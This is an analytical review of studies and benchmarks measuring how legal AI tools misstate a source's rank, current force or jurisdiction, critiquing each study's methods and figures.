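Magesh and colleagues published 20 of the commercial tools' wrong answers with explanations. Some that look like errors of rank are a different kind of error, judging by what an editor would have to change to correct them.

One answer from Westlaw's tool concerned pooled bank accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money. It reported that the Ninth Circuit had held that the interest belongs to the clients, and that using it for charity was automatically a "taking" of property under the Fifth Amendment. A panel of the court did hold this, but the full court then overruled the panel and applied a test that depends on the facts of each case. The tool described the panel's holding correctly but attributed it to the full court. This is a pure scope error because an editor could correct it by keeping the description and adding that the holding was a panel's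 and was later overruled.

Lexis+ AI made the opposite error when it discussed retaliation claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act. It stated that the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had not settled how closely an employer's action must be connected to the employee's leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* for one standard and two trial court rulings, from 2019 and 2020, for another. But *Lapham* is the controlling appeals decision, and both trial court rulings predate it. The tool found the right case but treated it as one opinion among several. This is also purely a scope error, because correcting it only requires changing the weight given to the cases.

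In the most striking example, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court's decision in *Davis v. State* had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court ruling on federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska decision doesn't mention *Millbrook*. This is probably a plain falsehood rather than a scope error, because the reversal never happened and the claim has no correct content for an editor to keep. Still, anyone who understood the ranking of courts could have rejected the claim without opening either case.

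Several of the other examples also involve rank or reach:

| What the tool wrote | What the source shows | Pure scope error? |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw: a court recognized users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life* | The defendant, the game's owner, had announced this, and the court was describing the announcement | Yes, force overstated |
| Practical Law: a dying person's statement could in theory be admissible in any kind of federal case | The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases | Yes, reach overstated |
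| Practical Law: a domestic violence restraining order can bar someone from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit | The Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional | Yes, reach overstated |
| Westlaw: *Doo v. Packwood* found a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable | The trial court found this, and the appeals court reversed it | Arguable |
| Lexis+ AI: a Nevada ruling cited precedent letting appeals courts change fee awards if they give reasons | The ruling stated the standard for trial courts awarding fees, not for appeals | No, the rule is wrong too |

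*Doo* is hard to classify. A court did make the finding, which suggests that the tool got only its rank and current status wrong. But a reader would think the case held the opposite of what it did, and Magesh and colleagues also list it as a misunderstood holding. Anyone counting scope errors will need a rule for cases like this, because appeal judgments routinely describe the rulings they reverse.

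The Fifth Circuit answer shows how quickly a correct label can become outdated. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's decision, *United States v. Rahimi*, in June 2024, so an answer that was wrong when the researchers tested it that spring might have been graded correct in the summer.

In the *Second Life*, Fifth Circuit and Eleventh Circuit examples, the tool cited a source that contradicted its answer. Better search alone would not have fixed these answers, because the search had already found a useful document. The error came when the model described the document's status or applied the document to the question.

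The *Second Life* answer also shows a gap in the estimate of 6% to 8%. Magesh and colleagues give it as an example of a reasoning error, a separate category from inapplicable authority. Pure scope errors across all categories could therefore be more or less common than the estimate. We can't tell which from the 20 examples, because the researchers picked them to illustrate different kinds of failure.

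These answers come from products as they were in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the language models such products can use have improved greatly since then. The companies now also market the tools for harder tasks. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Westlaw advertises a way to "compare statutes and regulations from all states with one easy search", and LexisNexis says its fifty-state surveys take minutes instead of weeks. Such a survey is useful only if it matches every rule to the right state. If the software swaps two states' deadlines, both entries are wrong even though the deadlines are real.

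### Legal agents tested on Chinese law

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, has a category for errors of rank and reach. It tests agents, which are systems that let a language model plan its work, call tools such as a statute search, and use what the tools return. Its 3,414 items on Chinese law come from existing test collections and recent national judicial exams. The researchers tested 18 combinations of models and agent software, including some built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

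One of their 27 error classes, "hierarchy error", covers confusion about a source's rank, its territorial scope or the authority of the government department behind it. Their examples are using a local regulation to override a superior statute and calling an administrative regulation a "law". In China, national laws outrank the central government's administrative regulations, and those outrank local regulations. This class is close to what a scope error means in law, but it leaves out a claim's date.

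A language model judged each run (one system's attempt at one item) by comparing the agent's full record of work, including its reasoning and searches, with a checklist for that item. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89% of its runs, and the worst did so in almost 99%. On closed questions, such as multiple choice, an average of 68% of the correct answers came with at least one substantive legal error in the agent's work, which a benchmark that marked only final answers would have missed.

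Both figures probably overstate how unreliable the agents are in ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues wanted to concentrate the test on hard cases, so they kept only the closed questions that six other models had failed on all four attempts.

The judge could also inflate the totals. It agreed with human experts on about 87% of the decisions they checked. Its mistakes matter more when a single one is enough to fail a run. Suppose the judge makes 20 independent checks per run and raises a false alarm on 3% of them. It would then wrongly fail 46% of error-free runs. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of applicable error classes that each run triggered, which is less sensitive to this problem. For substantive legal errors, that share averaged between 26% and 36%, depending on the system.

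The paper does not report how often hierarchy errors occurred, but one of its other statistics sets a limit. "Lift" measures whether two kinds of error appear together more often than they would by chance. If *P(s)* is the share of runs with error *s*, and *P(s, t)* is the share with both *s* and *t*, then:

Lift(*s*, *t*) = *P(s, t)* / (*P(s)* × *P(t)*)

Hierarchy errors and "doctrinal position confusion" had a lift of 7.07, where a lift of 1 means that two errors are unrelated. Doctrinal position confusion occurs when an agent mixes up the prevailing legal view with a minority one, or switches between views in the same answer.

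The runs with both errors can't outnumber the runs with a hierarchy error, so *P(s, t)* is at most *P(s)*, and the lift is therefore at most 1/*P(t)*. Since the lift is 7.07, *P(t)* can be at most 1/7.07, or about 14%. The formula treats both errors alike, so the same limit applies to *P(s)*. This means the judge recorded hierarchy errors in no more than about 14% of runs, and the true figure may be far lower.

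The judge may also have missed some of the agents' hierarchy errors. The definition of a hierarchy error includes territorial scope, but the judge's instructions mention only applying a lower-ranking law against a higher-ranking one and classifying an administrative regulation as a law. The judge might well have missed an agent applying one province's rule in another. It also had to ignore any class of error that the checklist marked as not applicable. The researchers' sample checklist, for a contract dispute under the Civil Code, marks hierarchy errors as not applicable because no sources conflict. If an agent had brought a local regulation into that case and called it national law, the judge would not have recorded a hierarchy error.

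Zhou and colleagues think the high lift points to a common cause, a failure to connect the ranking of sources with the positions those sources support. This is plausible, because a model that misjudges which source is superior could easily misjudge which view prevails. But the checklists could produce the same lift without that link. Suppose both classes apply to the same 14% of items and the two errors occur independently within those items. The lift would still be about 7, because neither error can be recorded on any other item. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to calculate the lift using only items to which both classes apply.

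The results also don't transfer directly to common-law countries. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may miss errors that matter under a doctrine of precedent, such as confusing binding with persuasive authority. The Eleventh Circuit example involves this error, which needs a separate test.

### What turns up in court filings

Court records show some of the errors that people have relied on outside benchmark tests. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites figures from a public tracker kept by Damien Charlotin. On October 19, 2026, the tracker listed 2,203 court matters worldwide involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

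The 933 matters include errors other than scope errors. A filing counts if it cites a contract case for a point of criminal law, or reports the opposite of what a judge decided. It may also count if it presents a trial ruling as binding precedent. The total doesn't separate these errors, so it can't show how many filings got only the authority or reach wrong.

The figures also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The tracker includes a mistake only if someone noticed it and connected it to AI. Scope errors are harder to notice than invented cases, and readers may blame them on ordinary carelessness, so the tracker probably misses a larger share of them.

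*Benchmarking Legal RAG* cites a figure of more than 400 court cases worldwide involving fabricated citations or statutes, and attributes most of the reported incidents to consumer chatbots rather than commercial research platforms. This doesn't show that the platforms are safe, because fabrication is the error legal databases are best at preventing, and counting fabrications makes the platforms look better than counting misused sources would. Demir describes an October 2026 order in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

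Newer general-purpose models did not consistently hallucinate fewer citations in a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models by Liu and colleagues, which Demir cites. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. The comparison covers hallucinated citations in general, so it is only indirect evidence about whether newer models better judge a source's rank and reach.

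Courts and regulators are responding mainly to fabrication. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer could quote a real Ohio decision word for word in a brief, wrongly describe it as binding in Texas, and still truthfully make that statement.

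## Can models tell when a ruling or statute has lost its force?

In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that jurors deciding on a death sentence could not consider statements about how the murder had affected the victim's family. The Court overruled *Booth* in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). The text of *Booth* didn't change, so a model can still quote it accurately and name the right court and year. But if the model presents the rule as current law, it overstates the authority of *Booth*.

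Relying on a ruling or statute that has lost its force is a hard error to catch because the evidence is in a later document. The model has to know about that document from training or find it by searching, and then change its answer accordingly. Some of the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested relied on overruled cases.

Rulings lose their force often enough to affect how people build legal software. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), which describes a search tool, cites an estimate that appeals courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The tool's developers decided against searching all case law because they could not reliably exclude decisions that were no longer good law. The tool instead searches defenders' earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases.

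### What citators record

Lawyers check a case's status with a citator, an index of everything that has cited it since. The entries include treatises and law review articles as well as later cases, according to Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification*. According to LexisNexis' *Shepard’s Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*, a publishing salesman named Frank Shepard invented the first citator in the 1870s, and law students still learn to "Shepardize" a case. Westlaw introduced its rival, KeyCite, in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law has BCite. Editors at these companies read later decisions and label how each one treated the earlier case, for example as "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished". Colored flags mark negative treatment.

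A lawyer who sees a flag on a case still has to read the later decision to know whether they can use the case. Vanderbilt University's research guide warns that the later court may have rejected it on a different issue from the one the lawyer cares about.

Citators also disagree with each other. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) reviews a study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had labeled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. By Niedringhaus's account, all three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs (15%). Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. A researcher who uses one citator as the answer key for a language model will therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

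### Finding the overruled case

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, avoided most of that uncertainty by using only cases that a majority of the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled. They collected 236 pairs, each made up of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. They gave five models the full text of the overruling decision, with a median length of 17,607 words, and set three tasks:

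- **Naming.** Which case or cases did *Hohn v. United States* (1998) overrule? An answer counted as correct only if it named all of them.
- **Confirming.** Did *Hohn* overrule *House v. Mayo* (1945)? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the right answer was always "true".
- **Rejecting the reverse.** Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? The right answer was always "false", because a court can't overrule a decision that doesn't exist yet.

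| Model | Naming | Confirming | Rejecting the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The researchers found three kinds of mistake in the naming task. Some answers were incomplete. *Payne* overruled both *Booth* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one response listed only *Gathers*, so a reader could go on citing *Booth*. Other responses named a case that the opinion merely mentioned. *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Crain v. United States*, but one model answered *Rogers v. Peck*. Still others named a case that didn't appear in the opinion at all. For *Garland*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided in 1925, eleven years after *Garland*.

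The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "false" would also get 100%. GPT-5 did lean toward "false", wrongly giving that answer to 55 of the confirming questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different kind of error. It named the overruled case correctly for 173 pairs but confirmed the relationship for only 100, and it answered "unknown" 131 times. In at least 73 pairs, it identified the overruled case but did not confirm the overruling when asked directly. Ignorance and poor reading are unlikely to explain those 73, so the model's threshold for answering "true" was probably too high.

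The models also did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 named the right case for 82% of overruling decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones, although the earliest group has only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to old-fashioned legal language, but the models may instead have learned the famous modern cases in training and needed the text less. The researchers always supplied the opinion with the question, so their results can't show how much the models relied on training rather than the text. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones may well read long opinions better.

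### Judging how a later court treated a case

Most negative treatment is milder than overruling. A model that calls a case "overruled" when a later court only distinguished it understates the case's authority. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether models could tell such treatments apart. They took Hellyer's annotated examples and kept 239 for which they could find the later court's opinion. They sorted 17 detailed labels into five classes and ranked the classes by severity:

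| Class | Severity | Typical labels | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | 5 | Overruled, reversed | 30 |
| Criticized or questioned | 4 | Criticized, called into doubt | 49 |
| Limited or distinguished | 3 | Distinguished, not followed | 156 |
| Conflict noted | 2 | Disagreement recognized | 16 |
| Neutral citation | 1 | Neutral | 10 |

The examples add up to more than 239 because Hellyer sometimes accepted more than one label.

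Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the five classes, with 79.1% correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed labels, with 67.7%. For comparison, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would get 65% on the five classes, and one that always answered "distinguished" would get about 55% on the detailed labels. Accuracy on the invalidated cases is a more useful measure for lost force, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized only 21 of those 30 cases (70%).

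Demir and Canbaz argue that accuracy counts all errors equally, although the most serious is mistaking an invalidated case for a neutral citation. That error could lead a lawyer to rely on a precedent that is no longer good law, whereas confusing "criticized" with "questioned" rarely matters. They therefore also measured how far each answer was from the correct one on the severity scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average.

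A model could score well on this measure by always choosing the middle class. If the error is the distance to the nearest acceptable label, this strategy would have an average error of at most about 0.51. That is lower than the error of three of the four models when they answered without worked examples, even though the strategy would label every overruled case as merely limited.

Some mistakes came from confusing a court's view of a precedent with its view of somebody's argument about that precedent. In one example, a court corrected a party who had read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly. The model classified the decision as narrowing *Kail*, but the court had treated the case neutrally. Other mistakes were closer to differences of legal judgment. One court complained that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. The model chose "criticized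 or questioned" and the answer key had "not followed", but either label seems fair.

The paper is unclear about how much text the models received. It states in one place that they received only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case, and in another that they received the whole opinion.

### Statutes that change or disappear

Statutes lose force through amendment and repeal, but an old version can still govern events that happened while it was in force. A model therefore has to determine which version applies to the facts.

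*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports that about half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her sister died. The court refused because the statute's list of heirs did not include siblings, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model reached the same result as the court when given the old text, and awarded the woman the money when given the current text.

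The researchers ran this comparison on 1,670 cases with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model received the sections the court relied on, either as they stood on the date of the decision or as they stand today. Judge models scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric for Thai bar exams.

Reading today's text lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points when the legislature had amended a section and 0.79 points when it had repealed one. In the repeal cases, the old section still governed the dispute but was missing from today's statute book, so the models had to answer without the relevant law. The study therefore shows how much a model needs the right version, not whether it notices a repeal. It doesn't test the opposite risk, that a model asked about current law will cite a repealed section as if it were still in force.

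Scores fell by 0.45 points when an amendment changed the rule, but did not fall when it changed only the wording. Checking the citations would hardly have revealed this difference, because the models still cited mostly the right section numbers.

In a separate comparison of 33 models on 500 of the cases, 27 scored 0.21 to 2.60 points higher with a tool that searched the law in force on the relevant date than when answering from memory. The other six scored slightly lower. Four of them never used the tool, one rarely used it, and one used it but gained nothing from the results.

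### When the text itself is misleading

A model that reads a document carefully can still get the law wrong if the document misstates it. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one affects the other, for example by repealing it, making it obsolete or extending its validity. Many of the questions depend on how much a repeal covers. One concerns a 1983 regulation that replaced the catch rules for saithe but left those for herring in place, and the model must choose which rules govern each fish on a given day.

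The models answered from memory, then with the true texts, then with altered ones. The alterations changed dates, the conditions for applying a rule, or which act took priority, and some added distracting material. The prompt included a warning that the texts might be incomplete or misleading.

| Model | From memory | With true texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
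| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so the altered texts pushed the two stronger models toward particular wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have changed many answers it had got right from memory.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on official-looking text, and that the problem is worst in law. The results fit the first conclusion, although a model that correctly applied an altered text would also be marked wrong. The claim about law is doubtful because, in a parallel test with medical questions, five of the seven models scored below 20% with altered texts, and four did worse in medicine than in law.

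The same thing can happen without tampering if a search returns an old document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

### Not knowing, not reading and not applying

A model that relies on a ruling or statute no longer in force may not have learned of the change, may have missed it in a long document, or may have failed to use information it had about the change. These causes need different fixes, but a single accuracy figure usually combines errors from all three.

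The first is the easiest to isolate. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 115 questions about German statutes amended after their training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until January 1, 2025, when email became enough. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions, but it fully applied the right version of the law on only 14%, and its reasoning was never fully correct. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so much of the 40% was probably luck. When the researchers supplied statutes filtered by date, the model applied the right version on about 74%. Most of its failures from memory therefore came from not having the new law.

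A model's failure to read the text is harder to isolate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.5% on the EU questions, where the texts averaged about 2,300 words. A preview version of the same model named the overruled case in 33.5% of the Supreme Court opinions, which were much longer. Length may explain part of that gap, but the EU questions were also multiple choice, with four options. A direct test would be to give a model the same question twice, once with the whole opinion and once with the overruling passage alone.

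The best evidence that models can learn a law and still fail to apply it comes from China, where a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of real disputes and asked which provisions applied. At their strongest reasoning settings, all nine scored above 0.70 out of 1 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the older law did. Most errors came from applying the Code to disputes the older law still governed.

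Yet the models did well when tested on both sets of law. They identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies. Recognizing an old provision is easier than recalling it for a new dispute, so these scores alone don't prove that the models had all the knowledge they needed.

Huang and colleagues also tested a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively. The reminder didn't give the answer or a rule for choosing a version of the law, but GPT-5.4's score on older-law cases rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.14 to 0.47. Such a reminder can't supply the text of a repealed statute, so the models must already have had the knowledge behind those gains. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from below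 0.03 to about 0.1, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lacked knowledge of the older provisions or still failed to use it.

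## Do models apply the rules of the right place?

A model that has the current version of a law can still apply it to someone the law doesn't cover. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants were correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. It also cites a guide to British employment disputes, which warns that general chatbots bring in law from the wrong country.

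If the user hasn't said where they live, the model has to guess, ask or cover several places, and current models often guess. When the user has named the place, the best models usually pick the right legal conclusion from a list, but they are much worse at citing the law behind it.

### When the user names no place

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every hint of a country. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models answered them, four from US developers and three from Chinese ones.

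Each model answered under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. One had no system prompt, one asked for direct and concise help, and one told the model to "give only one answer". The models gave 2,520 answers in total. An annotator fluent in both languages labeled the country whose rules each answer mainly used, without knowing which model had written it.

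| System prompt | Developers | Prompt language | US rules | China's rules | Another place's rules | Several places compared | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | US | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | US | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 0.6% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
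| One answer only | US | English | 69.6% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| One answer only | US | Chinese | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 39.6% |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6% | 46.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

Without a system prompt, most answers to the English prompts compared countries or stayed general. Asking for direct and concise help made little difference to how often models chose one country. When the models could give only one answer, 74.5% of answers to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used China's.

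The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. Models from Chinese developers used US rules more often than China's when the prompt was in English, even with no system prompt. All seven models showed the same tendency, but its strength varied. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its answers to English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

Wang and Suresh conclude that pressure for one answer makes models commit to one country. This is true overall, but not for Chinese developers' models answering in Chinese. Under that pressure, their share of single-country answers fell from about 63% to 53%, and their share of general answers rose from 18% to 47%. These models seem to have given a general principle as their one answer instead of choosing a country.

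To measure the effect of language, Wang and Suresh define a gap for each country's rules. If *p* is the share of answers that use China's rules, the China gap is:

China gap = *p*(Chinese prompts) − *p*(English prompts)

For US developers' models with no system prompt, this difference is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. The US gap uses the opposite order of subtraction because it measures how much more often English prompts lead to US rules. For the same models, it is 28.3 points.

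Both gaps were positive for both groups of developers in every condition, but their sizes are uncertain. Repeatedly resampling the models and prompts gave a 95% interval of 17 to 65 points for the 42.5-point gap. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is careful about jurisdiction, because a model that applied US rules to everybody in both languages would have a gap of zero, just like one that always asked where the user lived.

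The study has other limits. Its prompts are worded like encyclopedia headings, but someone who has just lost a job would probably mention a currency, an agency or a city. One person labeled all the answers, although a second coder agreed with the labels on 83% of a sample of 150 answers. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of language, because translation changes the wording too.

### Is a default an error?

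The labeling rules put an answer that opens with "In the United States" in the same category as one that describes the Internal Revenue Service without naming a country, so the 74.5% figure is not a rate of scope errors. Only the first answer names the country, which lets a reader in Toronto see that it may not apply to her.

A default can also be a reasonable guess. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, so most people who write that way may well want China's rules. English is weaker evidence of where somebody lives. Either guess can be wrong for the people Wang and Suresh have in mind, such as immigrants and international students. A student from Shanghai who rents in Los Angeles might ask in Chinese about a deposit and get an answer based on China's rules.

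*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that real people had asked chatbots in English, and judged the answers by a standard closer to a scope error. When a question gave no sign of a country, an answer failed if it presented American agencies, laws or dollar figures as if they applied everywhere. It passed if it clearly said that the information was American. Across three models, 9.1% of answers failed without web search and 13.1% with it.

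These rates are far lower than Wang and Suresh's, partly because answers that gave American rules passed if they were labeled as American, and because most of the questions did not depend on local law. Only 247 of the 3,077 questions were about legal matters, and many of the others were about health, money or relationships. The failure rate could be much higher among questions whose answers differ between jurisdictions.

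Failures rose overall with search, but it is unclear whether search caused the rise, because the researchers did not test whether it was more than chance. They tested only whether search reduced failures, and found a reduction for one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The standard is also hard to apply. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.28 on this criterion, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion raised it to 0.40, still the lowest of the reported criteria. They may have disagreed about cases such as an answer citing an American regulator's safety limit, which one reader could see as bias and another as good sourcing. A language model then graded the full set, so its grades depend on a distinction that people found difficult to make.

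### When the user names the place

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept the facts the same and changed the jurisdiction. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need the consent of a legal representative, before or after the purchase.

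The benchmark covers 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law. Each issue has seven sets of facts. A language model turned these into questions with plausible wrong options, some of which swapped the rules of two places. After checks by other models and by legally trained reviewers, 6,149 items remained.

The items come in three formats. In the single-place task, the question names one place and the model chooses a conclusion. In the joint task, each option gives a complete set of conclusions for China, California and Germany, and the model chooses the correct set. In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each place.

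| Model | Single place | Joint | Matching, all three right | Matching, China | Matching, California | Matching, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
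| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% |

The single-place and joint scores probably overstate how well the models do. A question was kept only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same answer and cited consistent sources. This filter removes many questions that strong models find hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how such models would do on the law of these places in general.

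Smaller models' accuracy still varied across the three places after this filtering. Qwen3-8B answered 95% of single-place questions correctly for China and 90% for California, but only 57% for Germany.

### Scoring the conclusion and its source together

A user who wants to rely on a conclusion needs to know which law supports it. Yang and colleagues therefore asked for citations and combined the two requirements in a metric called Grounded Joint:

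Grounded Joint = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (citation F1)

*N* is the number of questions. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's citations that are on the answer key and the share of the key's citations that the model gave, so it is low if either share is low.

Suppose the key lists one provision for each of the three places. A model reaches the right conclusion for all three and cites the right provisions for China and Germany, but cites the wrong section for California. Two of its three citations are on the key, and they cover two of the key's three provisions. Precision and recall are therefore both 2/3, as is F1, so the model's score on the question is 0.67. If any conclusion had been wrong, the score would be zero regardless of the citations.

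On single-place questions, GPT-5.6 scored 59.8% on this metric, compared with 99.6% for its conclusions alone. Models that nearly always choose the right conclusion often can't name the law it comes from. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best average over the three tasks, at 52.1%.

A California statute cited for a German dispute and the wrong paragraph of the German Civil Code both count as a missed citation, so a low score does not show that a model took its law from the wrong place. Citing a valid source that the answer key leaves out could also lower the score.

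### Do the models really confuse the places?

Yang and colleagues attribute the poor matching scores to a "binding gap", in which models recognize plausible conclusions but fail to connect each one with the right legal system. If they are right, the mismatches would be very clear scope errors. But the scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't fit this explanation well.

GPT-5.6 was right for each of the three places on between 46.6% and 50.7% of questions, and right for all three on 43.7%. If its errors for each place had been independent, it would have got all three right on only about 11% of questions. It usually got all three places right or all three wrong on the same question.

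GPT-5.6 got no place right on at least 42 of every 100 matching questions, assuming that the scores all cover the same questions. It made about 145 correct matches per 100 questions (47.6 + 46.6 + 50.7). It got all three places right on 43.7% of the questions, which accounts for about 131 of those matches. The remaining 14 or so were spread over the other 56 questions, so it got any place right on at most about 14 of those.

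It is strange that the model fails completely this often, because it chose the correct set of conclusions, with each conclusion matched to its place, on 98.1% of joint questions.

The citation scores look just as odd. Comparing Grounded Joint with the overall citation score gives a rough estimate of how well a model cited when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-5.6's citation F1 was about 37% on matching questions it got right and 5% on those it got wrong, while Claude Opus 4.8's was about 52% and 48%. A model that attached the right rules to the wrong places should still cite mostly the right laws, as Claude did, but GPT-5.6's citations were mostly missing when its answers were.

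The filter makes this result more surprising. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to agree on the matching questions too before the reviewers accepted them, yet their successors failed more than half of those questions. Both companies' newer models are unlikely to have lost that much legal knowledge.

A more likely cause is the output format. The newer models may have returned blank or incomplete answers, or used a layout the scoring program could not read. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a scoring defect in an earlier release of a different legal benchmark. The scoring program marked answers with accented letters as wrong, which understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. Yang and colleagues have not yet released their data, so outside researchers can't check whether something similar happened in *CrossLex*.

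Claude's 86.9% is probably a better guide to what a leading model from mid-2026 could do. Most of its errors also did not come from swapping the conclusions of two places. A swap makes both places wrong, but Claude got only one place wrong in at least two-thirds of the questions it failed. For that place, it may have chosen an invented option or reused another place's conclusion.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, are better evidence of confusion. It chose the right conclusion on 94.8% of single-place questions about China but matched China correctly on only 42.4% of the questions that involved all three places. When it failed a question, it usually still got some places right (1.4 on average), so a formatting problem is less likely to explain the failures. The model seems to have recognized most of the Chinese rules when they appeared alone but often failed to distinguish them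 from the other places' rules when all three appeared together.

### What retrieval and fine-tuning changed

Yang and colleagues also gave models the law itself. Their search system identified the place in the question, then ranked documents from that place's legal collection by the words they shared with the question. This improved the choice of conclusions in some settings but raised the Grounded Joint score only a little. The models still had to connect each document with the right conclusion.

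Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, helped more. The researchers trained smaller models on part of *CrossLex* with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones fixed. The models' citations and Grounded Joint scores improved substantially, and their conclusions remained highly accurate. Some of these models came close to or passed much larger commercial models, especially on citations.

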